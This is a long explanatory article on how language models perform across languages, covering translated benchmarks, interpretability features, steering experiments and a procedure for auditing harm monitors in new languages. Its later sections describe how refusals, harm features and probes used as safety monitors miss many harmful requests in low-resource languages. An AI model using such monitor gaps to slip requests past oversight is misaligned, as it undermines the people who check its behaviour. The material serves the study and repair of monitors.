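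Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shows a similarly small gap. It scored 95 in English and 94 in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and French in Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, which uses a shorter version of Global-MMLU.

### How translated tests can mislead

Translation errors in a benchmark can make a model's score understate its ability. Human translators translated the 250 school mathematics problems in MGSM, but a later revision corrected errors and ambiguities in 15.8% of the questions on average, according to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026). If a third of those flaws made a question unanswerable, they would lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which is more than the gap for Fable 5.2 in any language above.

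Even a well-translated question keeps its original subject, so a model can answer a question about American law in Yoruba without knowing anything about Nigeria. Global-MMLU labels the questions that depend on cultural knowledge, and the ranking of models changes when only those are scored. Other tests, such as INCLUDE, use locally written questions, but these differ from language to language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) gives the example of testing German on driving licences and French on other topics, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of language from that of subject.

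They also argue that most multilingual tests measure mathematics or factual knowledge rather than command of a language. They compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Scores on translated competition mathematics correlated at 0.94 with scores on a similar test in English, but at −0.09 with ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. The models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question.

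These correlations are rough because they come from only six model versions. They also concern differences between models. If one model solves a problem in English but fails on the same problem in Swahili, its mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation. The finding that models reason in English is more relevant, because a model that does so only has to understand the Swahili question, and could score well while still writing poor Swahili.

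### Translating into a language and back

To test writing as well as reading, Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. One chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. A judge model then compared the final English text with the original and deducted points for errors, with 80 as the pass mark. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed.

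| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.7 | 52.3 | 1.0 |

Each chain involves five translations, so errors add up. If every step succeeded independently at the same rate, a 59% pass rate would require 90% success per step, and a 97% pass rate would require 99.4%. Pass rates also vary among the low-resource chains. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5% of texts on the African chain but 40% on a South American one that includes Quechua and Guarani.

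Gemma 3 27B, in the last row, is the model in which Karne found features that miss Serbian. It isn't one of the best current models, so interpretability results for open models like this one may show larger language gaps than those models have.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages, one language at a time. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. That share is as low as 0.0001% for Fijian and for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Newer models are narrowing the gap.

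The models did much worse when they had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.36. A low score is unsurprising, because Burkert and colleagues had kept the sentences that current models found hardest. But the models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences rather than by rejecting correct ones.

Translating text into a language and back can't separate a failure to understand the language from a failure to write it, because the same model does both. This distinction matters when interpreting concept features. If a feature doesn't activate when the model reads Amharic, that could indicate poor comprehension, but it is weak evidence of how well the model writes Amharic.

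### Weak features and low scores in Gemma 2 2B

The most direct attempt to link feature activity to performance is the study of Gemma 2 2B by Sin and colleagues. From Neuronpedia, they took English phrases of about seven tokens, each centred on the token where a feature was most active. With machine translations into nine languages, this gave them about six million phrases. They measured 16,384 features in each of the model's 26 layers and compared average activations between two groups of languages:

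$$\text{gap} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}}$$

The high-resource group contained English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian, and the other group contained Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. The gap in feature activity between the groups was 18.06% in the first layer, peaked at 26.27% in layer 6 and ended at 19.89% in layer 25. It hardly shrank with depth, fluctuating between about 20% and 25% from layer 8 on.

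They also tested the model on ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU. These are the accuracies on the first two:

| Language | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Spanish | 45.1% | 63.0% |
| Italian | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Chinese | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Indonesian | 40.1% | 55.9% |
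| Catalan | 38.7% | 50.2% |
| Russian | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| Hindi | 30.5% | 39.8% |
| Malayalam | 26.3% | 29.4% |
| Marathi | 26.2% | 31.0% |

Languages with larger activation gaps from English had lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.95 on ARC-Challenge, −0.93 on HellaSwag and −0.95 on MMLU.

These correlations are very strong, but they rest largely on a contrast between two clusters of languages. Hindi, Malayalam and Marathi score far below the rest. Indonesian and Catalan score about as well as Russian, although the study puts those two in the lower group. Average activations are clustered too, at 0.05 to 0.12 of the English level in three languages, including Malayalam and Marathi, and 0.30 to 0.57 in the other six. Anything else that sets those three languages apart, such as their scripts or the amount of training text, would also correlate strongly with accuracy.

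A correlation across languages also doesn't show whether a weak feature is associated with a wrong answer to a particular question. In an invented example, a relevant feature fires on 90% of questions in Spanish and 50% in Malayalam, and the model answers 80% correctly in Spanish and 30% in Malayalam. Activity and accuracy are both lower in Malayalam. But if accuracy within each language is the same whether or not the feature fires, the feature can't help predict which questions the model will get wrong in that language.

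### Problems with the phrases and translations

The choice of phrases, which favours English over the other nine languages, also affects the headline gap if the high-resource average includes English, as the study's grouping suggests. Suppose that features were 36% as active in each of the other nine languages as in English. The high-resource average would be $(1 + 4 \times 0.36)/5 = 0.488$ and the low-resource average 0.36. That gap of 26% would match the largest one in the study, even with no difference between Spanish and Malayalam. The two languages do differ in the study's separate figures for each language, but the 26.27% doesn't measure that difference.

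The study also includes no English paraphrases, so it can't show how much of the gap between English and a language like Italian comes from rewording alone. Even in Karne's test, which selected features less strictly, features missed 7–15% of English paraphrases.

The machine translations are a bigger problem for comparisons among the nine other languages. Translation programs usually make more mistakes in languages with less training data, and a fragment of seven tokens gives them little context. If the Malayalam phrase no longer expresses the concept, the feature should not fire. Bad translations could therefore produce weak activations in the same languages where Gemma answers badly, even if its features worked perfectly. Professional translations of whole sentences, as in FLORES, would remove much of this problem.

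### Nearly doubling the activations in Malayalam

To see whether stronger activations would improve the answers, Sin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Let $u$ be the activation on an English phrase, $v$ the activation on its translation and $u_{\text{orig}}$ the English activation before fine-tuning. The loss was

$$|u - v| + \alpha\,\|u - u_{\text{orig}}\|^2$$

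The first term pushes the model to bring the two languages closer together, and the second discourages it from weakening English to do so. Training used 4,000 samples, updated layers 0 to 20 and targeted the activations in layer 20.

Activations rose in all nine languages, from 43% in Italian to 94% in Marathi. In Malayalam they rose by 88%. English kept more than 90% of its original activation. But the effect on Malayalam answers was mostly negative:

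| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.34% | 27.77% |
| HellaSwag | 29.44% | 27.03% |
| MMLU | 29.05% | 25.10% |

The paper's abstract describes "modest but consistent improvements", but the results in its appendix contradict this. The 1.44-point gain on ARC-Challenge may be noise. With 2,497 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On MMLU, the score fell by almost 4 points to the guessing level, a drop too large to attribute to chance over 12,414 questions.

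So making features more active is not enough to improve answers. The loss rewards only matching activation strength, so a model could satisfy it by activating the same features on all Malayalam text, whatever its meaning. Comparing activations on related and unrelated phrases would reveal this. The experiment doesn't show that weak features are harmless either, because Gemma 2 2B could barely answer these questions in Malayalam before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning may have damaged other abilities needed to answer them.

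### Adding features from successful English reasoning

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations without retraining it. They suspected that a model which solves a problem in English may also be able to solve it in Korean but fail to activate the right features.

They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in Korean, and recorded the most active feature at every token of its reasoning. Candidate features had to appear in the English solutions and never in the failed Korean ones. The most frequent candidates often reflected general writing habits, so they dropped the top half by frequency and kept those between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

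For each remaining feature $i$, they took the difference $w_i$ between its average activation in correct English solutions and in correct Korean ones. While the model worked in Korean, they added

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = \alpha \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

to the residual stream after layer 20 at every token it wrote. They repeated this for Thai, Vietnamese and Swahili, and with Spanish in place of English. The models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with existing dictionaries.

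Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of model, test and languages, by 0.25 to 5.6 points. With English as the source, Gemma improved from 78.4% to 82.4% on MGSM in Thai and from 75.6% to 79.2% in Swahili. Song and colleagues report that the method closes 25–33% of the gap with the source language, a range based on Gemma's averages on the two mathematics tests. On multiple-choice psychology questions, the method closed only 2–14% of the gap for Gemma.

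The method helped least where a model seemed to lack the ability altogether. Qwen solved 95.2% of the MGSM problems in English and 15.2% in Swahili. Adding the features raised the Swahili score to 19.6%, which closed 6% of the gap. Gemma's psychology score in Swahili was 8.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Adding the features raised it to 10.3%, but the gain might have little to do with reasoning, because many of the original failures may have been answers in the wrong format or cut off at the length limit.

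### Random features as a control

The researchers ran several controls with Gemma on MATH500, a harder mathematics test, to check whether the choice of features mattered. Gemma's accuracy in English was 56.9%.

| What they did | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Added the selected features | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Added the most frequent candidates | 46.0% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
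| Added random features | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Applied the selected features in reverse | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |

In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones. In Thai, the selected features gained one point, or three of the 311 problems. Only Korean showed a clear difference, since the selected features helped and the random ones hurt.

Suppressing features while the model worked in English gave similar results. Suppressing the features selected for Korean lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to 50.2%, while suppressing random features lowered it to 55.1%. Suppressing the features selected for Thai had little more effect than suppressing random ones, with accuracies of 54.0% and 55.2%. For Vietnamese, accuracy was 52.1% with the selected features suppressed and 55.5% with random ones suppressed.

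The selection also appears to have used the same problems as the test. MGSM has 250 problems in each language, and the reported scores cover all 250, including those used to select the features. Some features may therefore help on these problems but not on others. The features selected for Korean raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.6% to 78.8% in Bengali, but only from 74.4% to 74.8% in Telugu. This is only a partial check because MGSM contains the same problems in every language, so the features were not tested on new ones.

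A model might also improve by switching to the source language. The researchers checked for this with a language identifier. In 37 of the 40 combinations, the share of text in the intended language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The largest change was in Vietnamese with features from Spanish, where the share fell from 99.0% to 89.7% on MATH500. That combination also had one of the method's best results, recovering 54% of the gap.

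Of the 28 features selected for Korean, 25 also fired on Korean text. Some responded to ideas such as quantity or equality in both languages, usually less strongly in Korean. One peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. The weaker activity in Korean fits the hypothesis, but the selection method made it likely, because the researchers kept only features that were never the most active at any token of the failed Korean solutions.

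These also differ from the features that fail on living rooms or mice. The method adds the same vector at every token of every problem, so it can't restore a concept at the particular token where that concept's feature failed to activate. At most, it pushes the model towards a way of working associated with success in English.

### Signs of good reasoning that change with the language

Success may look different in another language, however. Ki and colleagues studied the written reasoning of four small models on mathematics problems in ten languages. They measured 16 properties of the text, such as the share of steps that check earlier work, and estimated for each language how well each property predicts a correct answer. If $z$ is a property measured in standard deviations from its average, they fitted

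$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and reported how much the predicted accuracy changes when $z$ goes from −1 to 1.

Most properties correlated with accuracy in the same direction in every language. Steps that contribute directly to the final answer, for example, were associated with higher accuracy. But on a corrected version of MGSM, more self-checking was associated with higher accuracy in English and lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. A model may check its work more often in Swahili because it has misunderstood the question, in which case the misunderstanding would explain the lower accuracy. With so many properties, languages and models, a few reversals could also occur by chance.

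The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, but on a separate model's embeddings of the written text, so the features don't show what happened inside the models that did the reasoning. These features gave similar results. Questioning how to interpret the problem was associated with 24-point higher accuracy in English, and questioning whether the problem statement contradicted itself was associated with 39-point lower accuracy in Bengali.

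This is a reason not to treat a feature's activity in English as the target for other languages. If a self-checking feature is more active in Swahili than in English, a monitor calibrated on English might classify the higher activity as a good sign when it is a warning. Amplifying the feature because it helps in English could also make the Swahili answers worse.

### Linking a missed feature to a wrong answer

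The correlation in Gemma 2 2B shows that features activate weakly in the same languages where the model scores low, but a shortage of training text could cause both. The fine-tuning experiment shows that activations can rise sharply without the answers improving. Direct intervention on the features provides the best evidence that they affect performance, though the controls support this clearly only for Korean.

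None of these experiments tests whether a model is more likely to answer a question wrongly when a feature for the question's content fails to fire. The Thai features that stayed just as active on invented answers don't show this either, because they represent the language rather than the content. Researchers could test it with Belebele, the multilingual reading test that Qian and Scherrer used. They could pick features that fire on an English passage and matter for its question, then compare the model's accuracy in Swahili when those features fire and when they don't. They would have to compare questions of similar difficulty, since hard passages might both weaken features and cause mistakes.

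Researchers could then restore each missing feature to its English level, only at the words where it should have fired, and increase a random feature by the same amount as a control. If the answers improved only when the missing feature was restored, its inactivity would reflect a real failure in the model. If they didn't, the model might already have the information in a form that the feature doesn't detect, and the feature's inactivity would be a poor measure of the model's understanding.

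## Harm and refusal features in other languages, and how to audit them

A feature that misses other languages does more damage if it is used to detect dangerous requests than if it detects an ordinary topic such as mice. A company that monitors its model for dangerous requests with a feature that works in English may miss the same requests in Swahili. The model's own refusals also tend to be less reliable in languages like Swahili, so both safeguards can fail on the same request.

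In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models harmful requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Many developers add a guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or answers. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one guard model covers 17 languages and another covers 119, but both rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data for their multilingual training.

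### Harm features in three models

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for features that predict harmful answers in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They took English questions about misusing technology and translated them with Google Translate into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Human reviewers accepted about 97% of a sample of the translations. Each model answered the questions, and three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. These votes agreed with human judgements about 94% of the time.

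The researchers read the features at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. For each feature, they calculated the mutual information between its value $s$ and the verdict $y$, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They then added a sign to show the direction:

$$\text{score} = \text{MI}(s, y) \times \text{sign}\big(\bar{s}_{y=1} - \bar{s}_{y=0}\big)$$

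The *harm features* for that language and layer were the five features most strongly associated with harmful answers, and the *harmless features* were the five most strongly associated with harmless answers. The same method gave five language features, with $y$ recording whether the prompt was in a given language.

A harm feature in this study therefore predicts what the model will do, and may not respond to harmful content in the question. Flagging dangerous requests requires a feature that responds to that content. The judges also counted incoherent answers as harmless, so in a language that a model writes badly, some features that predict harmless answers may only indicate that the model is about to produce nonsense.

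Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared sets of features with two measures. One is the Jaccard overlap. The other compares the directions of the five features in each set:

$$\text{similarity of } A \text{ to } B = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B}\, \cos(\mathbf{d}_a, \mathbf{d}_b)$$

For each feature in $A$, this finds the feature in $B$ that points in the most similar direction, then averages the cosine similarities. The second measure can detect similarity that the first misses. In the earlier toy example, the separate English and French living-room features have a Jaccard overlap of 0 but a cosine similarity of 0.5.

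| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in which harm and harmless features are both strongest in the last third of layers | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Layers where languages share these features most | middle | late | middle |
| Highest late-layer cosine between English and another language | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Late-layer cosine between harm features and language features | 0.30 on average | 0.34 on average | 0.08–0.13 |

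In Llama and Gemma, the features predict the answer best in late layers, but languages share them most in middle layers. An engineer who picks the layer where a feature works best in English may therefore pick one where it transfers poorly to other languages. In Qwen, however, languages share the features most in late layers, where the harm features for Arabic and Russian had a cosine similarity of 0.68.

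English was the most isolated of the eight languages in all three models, which is surprising given how much of the training text is English. One possible reason is that the models give fewer harmful answers in English. On a second set of questions, Llama gave harmful answers to 12% of the questions in English and 21–29% in Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Having fewer harmful answers makes the choice of five features noisier. A useful control would be to select features separately from two halves of the English questions. If the two halves shared few features, the low overlap between English and Russian would be weak evidence of a difference between the languages.

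Changing the selected features changed how often the models gave harmful answers, so the features have some influence on behaviour. Where the selected features lay close to the language features, the models tended to drift into another language and write less fluently, though this happened much less in Gemma. The judges treated incoherent answers as harmless, so such answers may account for some of the apparent gains in safety.

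A much smaller test, posted on a forum, found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that correlated with refusal in English but with non-refusal in Japanese. A commenter objected that Japanese refusals may open with a polite preamble, so cutting responses off at 30 tokens could have caused some to be mislabelled.

### Literal and localised prompts

A translated test set still contains the questions an English speaker would ask. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examined whether local phrasing matters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English questions that a model should not answer, then rewrote each question as people in their community would naturally ask it.

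The study uses a *refusal direction*, the difference between the average activation vectors on harmful and harmless prompts. If $\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}$ is this difference in English and $\mathbf{r}_{\ell}$ the difference in language $\ell$, the share of the English signal that remains is

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

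A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts differ as much along the English direction in Hausa as they do in English. Zero means the Hausa prompts don't differ along it, and a negative value means they differ in the opposite direction.

Oppong and colleagues measured this at layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The retained share was between −8% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. Local phrasing changed the share by at most about three percentage points. They conclude that safety training in English doesn't reliably transfer to these languages.

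This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harmless prompts came from different collections in different languages. The harmless Twi prompts, for example, came from English–Twi parallel text, and the English ones came from a dataset about prompt safety. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore also includes any difference in subject and style between the collections.

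An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose harmfulness adds the same vector, of length 1, in English and Twi. The difference between collections adds a separate vector of length 3 in each language, and the three vectors are at right angles to one another. The dot product of the two refusal directions is then 1, and that of the English direction with itself is $1 + 9 = 10$. The retained share is therefore 10%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

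The same problem may hide an effect of local phrasing. The researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both the literal and the localised prompts, so a large difference between collections would make the two directions look alike.

They also estimated that the models had about a 1% chance of beginning with a standard refusal phrase for both kinds of prompt. But they give no English figure for comparison, and a model can refuse in other words. They caution that the tokenisers split Amharic words into many pieces, which may distort the vectors. The retained share therefore can't show how much of the harm signal is missing, though refusals may still work poorly in these languages.

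### Directions and neurons that languages share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much more sharing across languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages. The refusal directions were roughly parallel, and changing a model along the English direction also affected its refusals in the other languages. However, harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English. Yoruba, the lowest-resource language in the set, was an exception because the models often failed to refuse in it.

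Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found that less than 0.3% of the neurons in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B matter for refusals both in English and in another language. Models were safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, compared English with nine other languages and found a similar pattern for connections between such neurons in successive layers.

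Greater proficiency in a language might lead a model both to share more neurons between that language and English and to refuse more reliably, so the correlation alone doesn't show that sharing causes safer behaviour. The intervention results are stronger evidence because, in both studies, interfering with the shared parts affected safety in several languages, while the same intervention on randomly chosen parts had little effect.

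Recognising a harmful request and refusing it may also be separate steps. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar but benign one, which avoids comparing mismatched collections of harmful and benign prompts. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, but the English one was 50–70% longer, so the same threshold could catch an English request and miss its translation. The refusal formed in later layers and relied on parts of the network that differed much more between languages.

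### How much the methods explain

Some of the disagreement comes from which prompts the researchers used to compute the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues left out harmful prompts that the model showed no sign of refusing, so their direction for each language describes cases in which refusal works. Oppong and colleagues did not filter prompts this way. If a model refuses one Hausa prompt in ten, Wang's method measures mostly that prompt, while Oppong's averages over all ten.

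How closely refusal directions match across languages also depends on the layer. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) applied the method of Wang and colleagues to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. But Bashkir aligned best with English around layers 35–40, and Tajik around layers 20–25. Researchers who check only one layer can therefore conclude that a signal is missing when it is present at another layer.

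Upadhyaya and Sikdar's results don't necessarily conflict with a shared direction, because a direction averages over everything that separates two groups of prompts. Two languages can have similar averages even if their five most predictive features differ. These features also predict the model's answer, so they may belong to the later, more language-specific step that Kompella and Mahajan describe.

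These differences can explain much of the disagreement about languages with plenty of text, but not all of the disagreement about low-resource languages. Ivanova used parallel prompts and still found that harmful and harmless prompts were barely separated in Bashkir and Tajik at layer 30. However, the prompts were machine-translated, and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the translations through related languages.

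Dense probes have led to a similar dispute. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction learned from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful prompts scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, so the team suspects that the model recognises harm but often fails to act on it. A threshold set on other languages would then be too high, and the team could often correct it with a few labelled examples.

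Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that such tests are too easy because the harmless prompts look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages with two sets of harmless prompts. The easy set contained ordinary instructions, and the hard set contained prompts that resembled harmful requests, the way a question about killing a frozen computer program does. The table gives some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B.

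| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A probe can succeed in the easy condition by detecting alarming words or a typical style, but in the hard condition it has to detect something closer to the meaning. In Amharic, it barely beat chance in the hard condition. The small loss that Wiryadi measured for dense probes in Indonesian doesn't rule out a much larger one in languages like Amharic.

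Bad translations could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by no more than 0.04 in the other two. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although translating back with the same program can hide some of them.

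The two conditions also differ in layer depth, which Balani and Panda don't separate from prompt difficulty. For each condition, they used the layer where the probe did best in English, which was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 of 28 for the hard ones. Late layers are often more language-specific, so depth may account for some of the loss. Testing the hard prompts at middle layers in every language would show how much.

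### What to include in an audit

Anyone who wants to rely on a feature or probe in a new language can test it there first. The procedure below follows Karne's study of Serbian in using parallel sentences and controls, but it chooses the sentences by their content, whether or not any feature fires on them.

The auditor first decides what the monitor should detect, which tokens it reads and what threshold it uses. The auditor then collects English sentences that clearly contain the content and has professionals translate them. Native speakers check that each translation still expresses the content. Nobody should use these sentences to choose the feature or train the probe, because that would make the English results look too good.

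| Texts | What they measure |
|---|---|
| English sentences with the content, and their checked translations | the miss rate in each language |
| Paraphrases in both languages | how much of the miss rate comes from a change of wording |
| Unrelated sentences in both languages | ordinary false alarms |
| Harmless sentences that resemble the content, in both languages | false alarms on difficult cases |
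| Sentences written by native speakers | content or phrasing that translations leave out |

Even a good probe should be tested on harmless requests that sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes on four models flagged 29% to 42% of a set of such requests. A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every request has a miss rate of zero.

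The auditor also runs a dense probe trained on separate English sentences on the same texts, at several layers, to help tell a gap in the model from a gap in the dictionary. If that probe fails too, the auditor trains one on examples in the new language.

The auditor should also check the feature's label, since it may be based only on English text. One way is to give the labelling model examples that strongly activate the feature, separately for each language, and compare the resulting descriptions. The model should also be given sentences on which the feature should have fired but didn't. If the label is accurate only for English, the auditor should add that limit to the label.

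### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests a feature that detects threats of violence on 300 threatening English sentences and their translations. Before starting, the auditor decides that the monitor may miss at most 15% of threats in any language. Each row of the table covers 300 sentences per language. The dense probe uses a threshold set on other English text.

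| Texts | Feature fires: English | Feature fires: translation | Probe fires: English | Probe fires: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 270 | 195 | 276 | 258 |
| Paraphrased threats | 261 | 189 | 270 | 252 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 12 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| Unrelated sentences | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The feature misses 30 of the 300 English threats, or 10%, and 105 of the translated ones, or 35%. For a miss rate $m$ measured on $n$ sentences, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

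$$m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

This gives intervals of 6.6–13.4% for English and 29.6–40.4% for the translations. The limit is 15%, so the feature passes in English but fails in the new language.

The gap is 25 percentage points. Because the sentences come in pairs, the auditor can calculate its uncertainty from the pairs on which the feature fires in only one language. Suppose it fires only on the English version of $b = 85$ pairs and only on the translation of $c = 10$. The interval is then

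$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 25 \pm 5.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The feature therefore misses roughly 19 to 31 points more of the threats in translation.

Rewording explains little of the increase in the miss rate, which rises only from 10% to 13% on the English paraphrases. False alarms are about equally common in both languages, so the feature isn't just firing less often across all prompts.

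The probe misses 8% of the threats in English and 14% in translation, so most of the information is evidently still in the model, in a form that a probe trained on English can use. The auditor can conclude that the feature misses much of this information, but not why. The feature may be too weak to pass its threshold, or another feature may fire instead. The auditor could distinguish these explanations by checking the feature's values before the threshold and searching for features that fire on the translated threats. The probe isn't ready for use either, because the interval around its 14% miss rate reaches 17.9%, above the limit.

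Bad translations might still explain some of the misses. The auditor can ask native speakers to review all 300 translations again, without telling them which ones the feature missed. Suppose they reject 12 of the missed sentences and 6 of the others. The feature then misses 93 of the remaining 282, or 33%, so the conclusion stands.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with only 3 false alarms in 300 sentences, but the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.3–2.9%. If a monitor read 100,000 messages in the new language and 100 of them contained a threat, it would catch about 65 threats and raise about 300 to 2,900 false alarms. A more precise estimate requires testing thousands of unrelated sentences, which are easier to find than more threats because the unrelated sentences need no translation.

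These results apply to one feature, one language and the kind of sentences tested. They don't show how well the monitor would handle slang or veiled threats, so the audit also needs sentences written by native speakers. An auditor who tests a hundred features should also expect chance to make a few look better or worse than they are, and should use new sentences to retest any that stand out.

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold for the new language. In the example, the lower threshold might catch another 50 threats but also flag 40 more of the look-alikes, so the auditor has to measure both rates again. Other options are a dictionary trained on multilingual text, which *Multilingual Steering by Design* recommends for steering, and a probe trained on several languages.

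Training a harm probe on more languages doesn't always improve it. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) describes retraining a harm probe on ten languages, with 6,000 examples in each. On a multilingual test, the average AUC across four model families fell by 0.006. It rose by 0.033 for Mistral and fell for the other three. An auditor should therefore repeat the whole test after any repair, using sentences that weren't part of the repair.
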